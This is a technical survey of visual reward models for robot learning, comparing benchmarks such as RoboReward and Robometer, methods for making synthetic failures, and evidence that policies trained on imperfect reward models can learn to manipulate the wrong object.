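With a visual reward model, a person can define a reward by typing an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". The best current models can tell most good attempts from bad ones, but their accuracy varies widely between robots. Much of the evidence of that accuracy comes from failures that researchers made by altering recordings of successes.

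### Scores from models with no robot training

The simplest approach is to use an existing model as it is. Models like CLIP turn an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, u and v, which point in similar directions if the caption fits the image. The reward is the similarity between the camera image and the instruction:

r = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

An image of a cup beside a sink shows almost the same things as an image of a cup in a sink, so a visual reward model may give them similar scores. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues note that these scores are not calibrated measures of progress and often need rescaling or a threshold before a robot can learn from them.

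Vision-language models can answer more direct questions. TOPReward asks the model whether the video shows the robot completing the instruction, and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. GVL asks how far the task has progressed in each frame, and shuffles the frames so the model can't simply give later ones higher scores.

These models tend to score a robot as if it were doing what the instruction describes. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each time step. GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that measured how much the image changed between frames, a measure that rewards any movement.

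### Elapsed time as a measure of progress

Training a model specifically to score robots requires videos with a correct score for each frame. Writing these scores by hand would take too long, so most researchers use elapsed time. In a successful video with T frames, frame t gets the label

p = t / T

For example, *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labels them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

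This assumes that the robot makes steady progress. Suppose a robot takes two tries to put a cube in a box, in a 20-second recording:

| Time | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | The gripper picks up the cube | 0.20 |
| 8 s | The cube falls | 0.40 |
| 8 to 13 s | The arm waits while the cube rolls to a stop | 0.40 to 0.65 |
| 14 s | The gripper picks up the cube again | 0.70 |
| 18 s | The cube is in the box | 0.90 |
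| 20 s | The operator stops recording | 1.00 |

The label keeps rising after the cube falls, and waiting accounts for a quarter of the total. The two grasps look nearly identical but have labels of 0.20 and 0.70, so a model given one frame at a time will probably learn to predict a value in between. The last two seconds also train the model to treat a cube in the box as an unfinished task.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, fix the last of these problems. They watched ten recordings from each data source, marked when the task was finished, and labelled every later frame 1. The cutoff was usually 80 to 95 percent of the way through. Where end times varied too much for a single cutoff, they did not use the progress labels. A cutoff does not correct the labels for waiting, retries or a dropped cube.

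Elapsed-time labels also make test results hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on these labels and reduced its average error on new frames from 0.378 to 0.302. But if the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 labels, a program that always answered 0.5 would have an error of only 0.273. That program would be useless as a reward, while policies trained on the fine-tuned model's scores improved in simulation, so average error is a poor guide to whether such a model is useful.

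### Making failures out of successes

Most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, because researchers collected them for behavioural cloning. Open X-Embodiment, for example, has about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. A reward model trained only on successes can reach zero error by giving everything the top score. It would then be useless for RL, where most early attempts fail.

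Recording real failures takes robot time, so researchers alter successful recordings instead. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, keep the video and change the instruction. One of their examples is a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on a stove:

1. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans instructions that this final state would satisfy to different degrees.
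3. A smaller language model, Qwen3, writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and scores against the video, and the program rejects any that don't match.

The table shows what the result might look like. The instructions about the shelf and cleaning come from the paper. The other instructions and the exact scores are illustrative.

| Instruction for the same video | Score | Reason |
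|---|---|---|
| Put the pepper in the pot | 5 | The robot did this |
| Stand the pepper upright in the pot | 4 | The pepper is in the pot but on its side |
| Put the pepper in the pot and put the lid on | 3 | A major requirement is missing |
| Put the pepper on the shelf | 2 | The robot moved the pepper, but not to the shelf |
| Clean the pot on the stove | 1 | The robot did nothing relevant |

The images are the same in all five cases, so a model can get the scores right only by using the instruction.

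Lee and colleagues also cut videos short and keep the original instruction. If the video stops while the gripper is holding the pepper above the counter, the robot has made some progress but has not finished.

Liang and colleagues give a reward model examples of undone progress by playing part of a video backwards. If a clip runs forward to 80 percent of the recording and then back to 40 percent, its progress labels rise to 0.8 and then fall to 0.4. In a video of a pepper being put into a pot, for example, the reversed part shows the pepper coming back out.

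All of these artificial failures consist of competent movements, so the gripper never misses or crushes the pepper. Some reversed videos are also physically impossible, such as water flowing up from a cup into a jug. Zhang and colleagues warn that implausible failures can introduce exploitable artifacts. For example, a model might learn to recognise water flowing backwards, which would not help it recognise a spill.

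### RoboReward's benchmark

Lee and colleagues combined original and altered videos from Open X-Embodiment with recordings from RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts by robot policies. This gave them 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for a benchmark. No task description appeared in more than one set. A person checked every benchmark example and discarded those whose score the video did not support.

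RoboReward 4B and 8B are two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, fine-tuned on the training set to score whole episodes from 1 to 5. The paper compares them with 20 other models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2, and always answering 5 would give an error of 2.

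| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena | Lowest and highest error on any data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.100 to 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.158 to 1.592 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.211 to 1.366 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.330 to 1.933 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.420 to 1.423 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.300 to 2.070 |

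RoboReward 8B had the lowest overall error, although it is probably much smaller than the commercial models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained to reason about robots, ranked 11th.

The overall error is an average over 23 data sources that count equally, so RoboArena has only 1/23 of the weight even though it supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes. Fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's error by only 0.079 on RoboArena, the main source of real failures, compared with 0.234 on the other sources, where most of the failures are altered successes like those in the training set.

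The benchmark probably favours GPT-5 mini too. The same version of GPT-5 mini planned the new instructions and rejected examples whose scores it disagreed with, and the people checking the benchmark saw its explanations. This may be why it beat the larger GPT-5.

Accuracy also varied widely between robots. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place recordings, but 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel. On Austin VIOLA, a set of household tasks such as making coffee, its error was 1.200, while Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.100. Most sources contributed fewer than 100 episodes, so these figures are imprecise, but an engineer with a new robot can't assume that the most accurate model overall will be the best choice.

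Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model on less data to see how much the artificial failures mattered:

| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or new instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures greatly reduced the overall error, but most of the failures in the benchmark were also artificial. On RoboArena, training on artificial failures made almost no difference. They may still help models recognise real failures, because all three training sets already included real failures from the type of robot used in RoboArena. Researchers would need to test the models on real failures by other robots to find out.

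### From accurate scores to trained policies

A reward model is useful for RL only if policies improve when they train on its scores. Lee and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, using versions of a reward model from before fine-tuning and from several points in its training. More accurate versions produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

This supports using accuracy to choose between versions of a reward model. It is weaker evidence about different models or new robots, because all the fine-tuned versions learned from the simulator used for the test. High accuracy on recorded attempts also doesn't guarantee that a robot trained on the reward will behave well, as Tien and colleagues found with their feeding and scratching rewards.

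In the simulations, policies also learned faster when a trained reward model scored their progress than when it judged success or failure. Rounding progress to five levels made little difference, so the researchers chose a scale from 1 to 5, which people can apply more consistently than a continuous one.

They then trained policies on a physical WidowX arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. RoboReward 8B, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 or a person supplied a reward at the end of each episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials with 95 percent Wilson intervals, which show the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with each result.

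| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% (1 to 24) | 10% (3 to 30) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% (3 to 30) | 45% (26 to 66) |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% (30 to 70) | 80% (58 to 92) |
| Person | 75% (53 to 89) | 90% (70 to 97) |

RoboReward clearly improved on the starting policy in both tasks. Its advantage over Gemini is fairly secure on the monkey task (p = 0.014 in Fisher's exact test) but borderline on the drawer task (p = 0.048). We can't tell from these trials how close RoboReward comes to a human rater. On the monkey task, the results are consistent with anything from no advantage for the human rewards to an advantage of nearly 50 percentage points. Gemini's improvement on the drawer task, from 2 successes to 9, is probably real (p = 0.03), although Lee and colleagues describe it as minimal.

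These intervals account only for chance variation across the 20 trials. Repeating the training might also have produced different policies. The training algorithm, DSRL, kept the pretrained policy fixed and learned only what noise to feed into it. This probably limited how far the robot's behaviour could shift towards strange actions that the reward model would score highly.

Some of Gemini's mistakes were obvious. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed but 2 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey still in the gripper above the towel. Google DeepMind has since released a successor, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 (cited in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, 2026), so these results do not show what its newest robotics model can do.

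### Robometer

Robometer learns from comparisons as well as progress labels. It's hard to say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each frame, but easy to say that it is worse than a success. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the 4B version of Qwen3-VL to produce three outputs:

- the progress at each frame of a video, as probabilities over ten levels;
- the probability that the robot has succeeded by each frame;
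- which of two videos better follows the instruction.

Training Robometer minimises the sum of the errors on its three outputs. Each comparison pairs a success with a real failure, a video that matches the instruction with one of a different task, or a normal video with a rewound one. A robot trained with Robometer gets its reward from the progress output, so the comparisons help only by improving the network that all three outputs share.

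Robometer processes both videos together before selecting one. Liang and colleagues also tried scoring each video separately and fitting the Bradley–Terry formula, but this nearly halved the model's ability to rank attempts.

The training set, RBM-1M, has about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. About 140,000 come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those trajectories are simulated. The data includes far more failures than RoboReward's, but relatively few of them are by physical robots.

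The table shows results on videos from three universities that none of the models had trained on. "Rise over time" is the correlation between the scores and elapsed time in successful videos. "Ranking" is Kendall's τ, which measures how well the model orders failed, mediocre and successful attempts on a scale from −1 to 1, as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means 82 percent of pairs are in the right order.

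| Model | Rise over time | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer without comparisons or failed attempts | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Training on comparisons and failed attempts doubled Robometer's ranking score but hardly changed how its scores rose over time. A model trained only on elapsed time can therefore look excellent on successful videos and still be poor at recognising failures. Rewound videos were the most important kind of comparison, and leaving them out reduced the ranking score from 0.64 to 0.48.

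On the RoboReward benchmark, a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had an error of 0.75. It did better than RoboReward 4B, which uses the same base model, but worse than RoboReward 8B.

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to train policies on a physical Franka arm, with 20 test trials per policy. When the task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack, success rose from 20 to 85 percent with Robometer, compared with 55 percent with RoboReward 4B. When the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid, success rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer and stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward. The difference between the two reward models is statistically significant for the corn task (p = 0.004) but not for the bowl task (p = 0.08). The setup also suited Robometer better, because RoboReward had to score unfinished episodes and decide when to end them, although it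 was trained only on whole episodes.

### What the different tests measure

These results come from several kinds of test, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Zhang and colleagues separate the tests by the property each one measures. For each kind of test, the last column of the table gives an invented example of a flawed model that could still pass.

| Test | Question | A flawed model that could pass |
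|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Does the score match how much of the task is complete? | One that always answers 5, if every test video is a success |
| Consistency over time | Do scores rise during a successful video? | One that only measures elapsed time |
| Ordering | Do better attempts score higher than worse ones? | One that gives every failure 0.89 and every success 0.90 |
| Task grounding | Does the score change when the instruction changes? | One that checks for the right object but ignores what happens to it |

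RoboReward's benchmark mainly measures calibration, although the changed instructions also test task grounding. Kendall's τ measures ordering. Better calibration does not guarantee better ordering. The 8B RoboReward model was much better calibrated than the 4B version on RoboReward's own benchmark, but no better at ordering attempts in Liang and colleagues' tests.

The type of test also affects which uses of a model the evidence supports. A model that ranks robot behaviour well can be used to pick the best of several recorded attempts. Ending an episode when the score passes a threshold requires calibrated scores as well, because a failed attempt that scores 0.89 may end the episode too early.

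Task-grounding tests differ in difficulty. Liang and colleagues paired successful videos with instructions for other tasks, and Robometer gave most of its reward to the correct pairs. A model can often pass this test by noticing that the video shows a towel while the instruction mentions a marker. It's harder to notice that a robot has opened the wrong drawer, a failure that became more common when Luo and colleagues trained a policy on Robometer. The wording of the instruction may also matter. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) is about reward models that contradict themselves when someone paraphrases the instruction.

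Zhang and colleagues also list tests of uncertainty, which check whether a model can detect when a video doesn't show enough to judge. A model that always gives a confident score would be risky if the gripper often blocks the view of the object.

An improved policy does not show that a reward model is faithful either. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result also depends on how the robot explores, how the policy is designed and how the researchers reset the scene. A reward model that cannot distinguish a proper grasp from a precarious one may still train a robot to reach for the right object.

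### Newer models and scores

By November 2026, general-purpose models had overtaken both RoboReward and Robometer on the two teams' own benchmarks, given suitable prompts. Memmel and colleagues' method, D&A, tries to stop a model from assuming success by separating the description of a video from its assessment:

1. The model lists the objects in the scene, whether or not they matter to the task.
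2. A separate call to the model describes what happens to them in the video, without seeing the instruction.
3. A third call receives the description and the instruction but not the video. It writes down what success would look like and scores each moment from 0 to 1.

For the folded shirt, the description should mention folding, and the third step should then give a low score for unfolding.

With GPT-6 Astra, D&A did better on RoboReward's benchmark than all the other methods compared, including RoboReward and Robometer. On Robometer's ranking test, D&A reached 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 0.64 for Robometer.

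Memmel and colleagues also built a harder benchmark with 54 videos of tasks such as measuring out exactly 16 grams of coffee beans. D&A had a ranking score of 0.67 when it used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, compared with 0.56 for Robometer and 0.43 for RoboReward. In one pair of videos, Robometer gave nearly the same score to a robot that pressed the enter key and one that stopped just short of it.

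Each part of the method seems to matter. In an ablation on Robometer's test, a single direct prompt scored 0.486, and asking for a definition of success raised the score to 0.561. Separating description from assessment then lowered it to 0.457, because the descriptions left out important objects. Adding the list of objects raised the score to 0.626.

D&A also worked as a reward on a physical arm. The task was to put fruit in a bowl, but the starting policy kept picking up a toy ice cream cone and succeeded 10 percent of the time. After about 90 minutes of training with D&A, it succeeded every time. When trained with TOPReward, which gave high scores for picking up either object, it succeeded 5 percent of the time.

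*RoboJev* (2026) is an open model that judges only whether an attempt succeeded. Its developers have not yet tested it in policy training. *RoboValue* (2026) is a benchmark that combines simulated and real tasks.

D&A is slow and expensive because it calls a large model several times per video. It can reward only what a description captures, so it is poorly suited to tasks that depend on exact distances. The description can also be wrong. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to describe the video of the closed drawer, without mentioning the task, the model wrongly described the gripper as closing around the handle and pulling. A step that uses only the description could not have caught that mistake.

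## What policies do when trained on visual reward models

A visual reward model can score recorded attempts accurately and still train a robot badly, because training changes which attempts the robot makes. An engineer will notice if the score rises while the robot never succeeds, but the problem is much harder to notice if the robot's success rate rises too.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL, without any robot training, whether a simulated arm had finished a pick-and-place task with a nut, and used its answer as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often answered yes as soon as the gripper picked up the nut.

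Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training starts. It takes three to ten demonstrations in which a person has marked the moment of success, and cuts each one short at every time step to make many clips. A second model looks at clips that the reward model misjudged and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the wording if it improves

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

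The weight is small because a false success does much more harm than a missed success. However, a wording that makes the model always answer "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the program repeats the search from several starting points and keeps the best result. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better on various simulated tasks, and a physical arm learned to put a lid on a pot. But all the clips come from competent demonstrations, so the search never tests a wording on an arm that picks up the wrong object.

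Reward models trained on robot videos tend to harm a policy less, but they may not improve it much. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting policy with several rewards in the ManiSkill3 simulator.

| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
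| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The ranking of the rewards comes from training only one policy per reward, so it could easily change with more runs. Even the simulator's own reward added only 5 points, which makes the others hard to tell apart.

On physical robots, researchers used reward models' scores to decide which of 60 recorded attempts a robot should imitate. Qwen3-VL's scores raised success at pulling a tissue from a box from 5 to 57 out of 60 trials, but lowered success at opening a drawer from 28 to 11. Scores from the researchers' own fine-tuned model improved success on all four tasks tested.

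### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues designed *CriticHack* to record what the robot does when it fails, which a success rate leaves out. In their main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator measures both distances, while the reward model receives only camera frames and the instruction.

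The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Each run then fine-tuned it with PPO for 5,040 episodes. One set of runs used Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame as the reward, and the control runs used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

| Reward | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
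|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion measure | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95 percent interval for the last figure runs from −2.0 to +5.2, so training on completion left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged. The policy, task and optimizer were the same in every row, so the reward must have caused the difference. Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs and in three more that the researchers ran later on a second machine.

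The failure rate also understates the problem because it leaves out attempts in which the robot opens both drawers. When those are included, the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and 5.0 with the completion measure.

Robometer's published recipe penalizes the robot for each step and ends the episode when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89 percent of wrong-object failures but only 73 percent of successes. It also did so earlier in the wrong-object failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 in successes. The recipe therefore gives the robot a smaller total penalty, on average, for opening the wrong drawer than for opening the right one.

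The researchers then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, without any further training, for 120 trials per row.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with an interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. After training with Robometer, the arm opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one, even though its success rate had gone up.

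### Why the reward model looked accurate

Engineers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures, and that task success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

On the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success had an 85.0 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure (an AUROC of 0.850, where guessing gives 0.5). Against wrong-object failures alone, the chance was 53.9 percent. The overall figure hides this because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. In the other 352, the robot mostly made little progress, and Robometer ranked successes above these 91.4 percent of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

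0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction and rescored the same videos. The table gives the average scores for 3,584 attempts by the starting policy and the trained ones, excluding the other failures.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened only the upper drawer |
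|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer gave higher scores to opening the middle drawer even when the instruction named the top one. It can distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not the named drawer from another. Liang and colleagues had trained it to give no reward to videos of other tasks, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent this error. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples that show the same action on another object in the scene.

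### How optimization reweights behaviour

Poor discrimination between drawers explains why Robometer rewards the wrong one, but not why success and wrong-object failures rise together. For that, we need a model of what fine-tuning does. A common one assumes that training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the score of a whole attempt, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's attempts. A small β means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimization.

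Suppose we take a little probability away from attempt A and give it to attempt B. The objective changes in proportion to

[r(B) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))] − [r(A) − β log(π(A)/π₀(A))]

At the best policy, no such move can help, so r − β log(π/π₀) must have the same value for every attempt. Solving for π gives

π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so successes and wrong-object failures should both become more common. A reward model can therefore make a robot choose the wrong drawer more often even if it scores the right drawer higher, as long as the wrong drawer scores well above the robot's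 average attempt.

We can estimate the size of the effect by assuming that every attempt scores the average for its type and setting 1/β = 2. The other failures must average about 0.18 for the overall mean to be 0.32.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(2 × score) | Share × multiplier | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% | 27% |
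| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% | 48% |

Dividing each product by their total, 2.081, gives the predicted shares. The match is close partly because of the choice of 1/β, since a larger value would have predicted more change. The rule is useful mainly for predicting that both successes and wrong-object failures will replace the other failures.

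The calculation leaves out the spread of scores within each type. If half the attempts of one type score 0.3 and half score 0.9, their average multiplier is 3.94, compared with 3.32 if they all score 0.6. Training also favours the higher-scoring attempts within each type. In the simplified calculation, the average score rises from 0.32 to 0.42, but in the experiment it rose to about 0.46.

Luo and colleagues avoided this simplification by reweighting the 512 recorded attempts individually. They chose β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases, averaged over all eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Some error is unavoidable because reweighting only changes how often the robot does things it already did, while PPO can teach it new behaviour.

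Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter more than the averages. One experiment on this effect used a policy whose wrong-object failures usually outscored its successes. Training left the policy frozen and chose only which of 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into it. In one Robometer run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. An engineer would notice that drop, but milder optimization against the same reward model can look like progress.

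### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

The rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before training. In their second task, the arm must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy that is either blue or nearly the same red.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct stack rather than a fumbled attempt. The researchers therefore based their prediction on which of the two stacks scored higher. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was, so they predicted that wrong stacks would increase if the decoy was in that position.

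| Target's position | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the last row, the policy trained with both colours and had the same position preference for both. Robometer gave very low scores to stacks of the blue decoy, so the target's position scored higher on average.

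All three predictions were correct. In the placement where the increase occurred, policies trained on true success stopped stacking the decoy, so the task was learnable. The first two rows differ only in which cube is in which position, so an engineer who tested just one arrangement could conclude either that Robometer works perfectly or that it is useless, depending on the arrangement.

### A check before training

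The same reasoning gives a check that an engineer can run on a new reward model:

1. Run the starting policy on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Expect more wrong-object failures if their average score is higher than that of the attempts they would replace.

The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. The check was correct for all nine sets of simulated training runs, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training.

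Real images seem to be no safer. In the starting policy's trials on the physical arm, Robometer gave an average score of 0.59 to wrong-object failures and 0.34 to successes, though these averages come from only 10 and 13 trials. The average across all trials was 0.10.

The fourth step requires some knowledge of the policy. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it should be compared with the average of all attempts. The same comparison would have given a false alarm for stacking in the table's second row, where decoy stacks averaged about 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. The check also covers only labeled failures. If nobody labels attempts in which the robot slams the drawer, the check cannot predict whether training will make slamming more common.

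### Putting the other objects back

If a wrong-object failure scores well because the images show a drawer opening, one remedy is to remove the drawer's movement from the images. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues restored the simulator to the moment of each of the eight frames that Robometer would receive. They put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, rendered the frames again and gave the new ones to Robometer.

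With these re-rendered frames, the average score of a wrong-object failure fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell from 0.64 to 0.61. The check therefore predicted that wrong-object failures would not increase, and training confirmed this. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, similar to the results with the completion measure. In the stacking placement where wrong stacks had reached 69 percent, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical arm, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials.

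Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. Two simpler fixes failed:

- The researchers tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because naming the top drawer had raised the scores of correct attempts.
- They also tried giving no reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer that far, and training reduced the number of successes to 25.

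Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that can restore past states. A robot learning in a real kitchen has no such simulator. The method also hides damage. If the arm knocks over a vase while opening the drawer, the frames that Robometer scores still show the vase upright.

An alternative is to multiply Robometer's score by the output of a small classifier that predicts success, here trained on 384 labelled drawer attempts. Starting from a different drawer policy, training on the combined reward raised success by 15.5 points with no clear change in wrong-object failures. Training on Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. But someone has to label attempts for each task, which is work a learned reward is supposed to avoid.

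### The case for collecting bad behaviour

A more general remedy is to train the reward model on better examples of failure. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should collect and publish far more recordings of bad robot behavior. Teams often discard these recordings.

Three reward models were tested on real attempts that people had scored: ReWiND, which learns from altered successes; Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress; and GPT-5 with GVL's prompting method. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72 to 77 percent of the time. On tasks that involved tools, they agreed 52 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a separate example, a two-handed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but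 the scores kept rising.

The researchers then added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Videos improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, and videos with a score for every moment improved it by about 10 percent even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so an engineer might need to record new failures for each task. The researchers measured only agreement with people and did not train any policies.

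Tian and colleagues respond to several objections. Vision-language models have already seen many accidents online, but few of those show robots or come with a person's judgment of what to penalise. Cameras miss force and touch, but people can judge these attempts without them. Some researchers would prefer models that report their own uncertainty, but Tian and colleagues reply that nobody can measure how often a model wrongly approves a failure without failures to test it on. This last argument seems the strongest, because it applies even if training on failures turns out not to help much.

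The drawer results suggest that more failed attempts in the training data won't be enough to solve the problem. Robometer had trained on many and still could not identify which drawer the instruction meant.

### Four ways to collect failures

Which failures are worth collecting? Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources by fine-tuning Robometer on each:

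- **Hand-guided failures.** An operator moves the arm through a mistake, resets the scene and replays the movement on camera. This is the most expensive source.
- **Policy attempts.** The robot runs its existing policy, and a person labels what happens.
- **Human videos.** A person makes the mistakes with their own hands, so the robot isn't needed.
- **Simulated failures.** A program replays a successful attempt in a reconstruction of the scene and spoils it, for example by releasing the object early. The simulator labels the result automatically.

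π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, then trained on a physical arm with each version of Robometer. The three tasks were taking a lid off a pot, pouring, and stacking cups. Each policy had 20 test trials.

The average success rate was 40 percent with the original Robometer and between 60 and 73.3 percent with the four fine-tuned versions. Hand-guided failures gave the highest average, but with 60 trials per average, 73.3 percent is not clearly better than 60. The results support collecting some failures for the task at hand, but they don't establish which source of failures is best.

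On the cup task, training with the original Robometer reduced the policy's success rate from 45 percent of trials to 5 percent, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008, Fisher's exact test). Some cups were already stacked at the start, and in an example video Robometer scored the task as about half complete before any cup had moved.

This happened even though, in every run, the robot also received a reward of −1 per step until a person marked the task as complete. The experiment therefore tests Robometer as a source of hints about progress, not as a replacement for human supervision. It also shows that bad hints can still mislead a robot when the success signal is correct.

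Adding failure data improved Robometer only up to a point. On a test set of 250 recorded attempts, training on ten policy attempts per task helped about as much as training on five hand-guided ones, but training on twenty policy attempts made the model worse than adding none. Up to ten simulated failures per task also helped, but 25 or more made the model worse than the original. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained longer on larger sets, so the extra training may have caused the decline.

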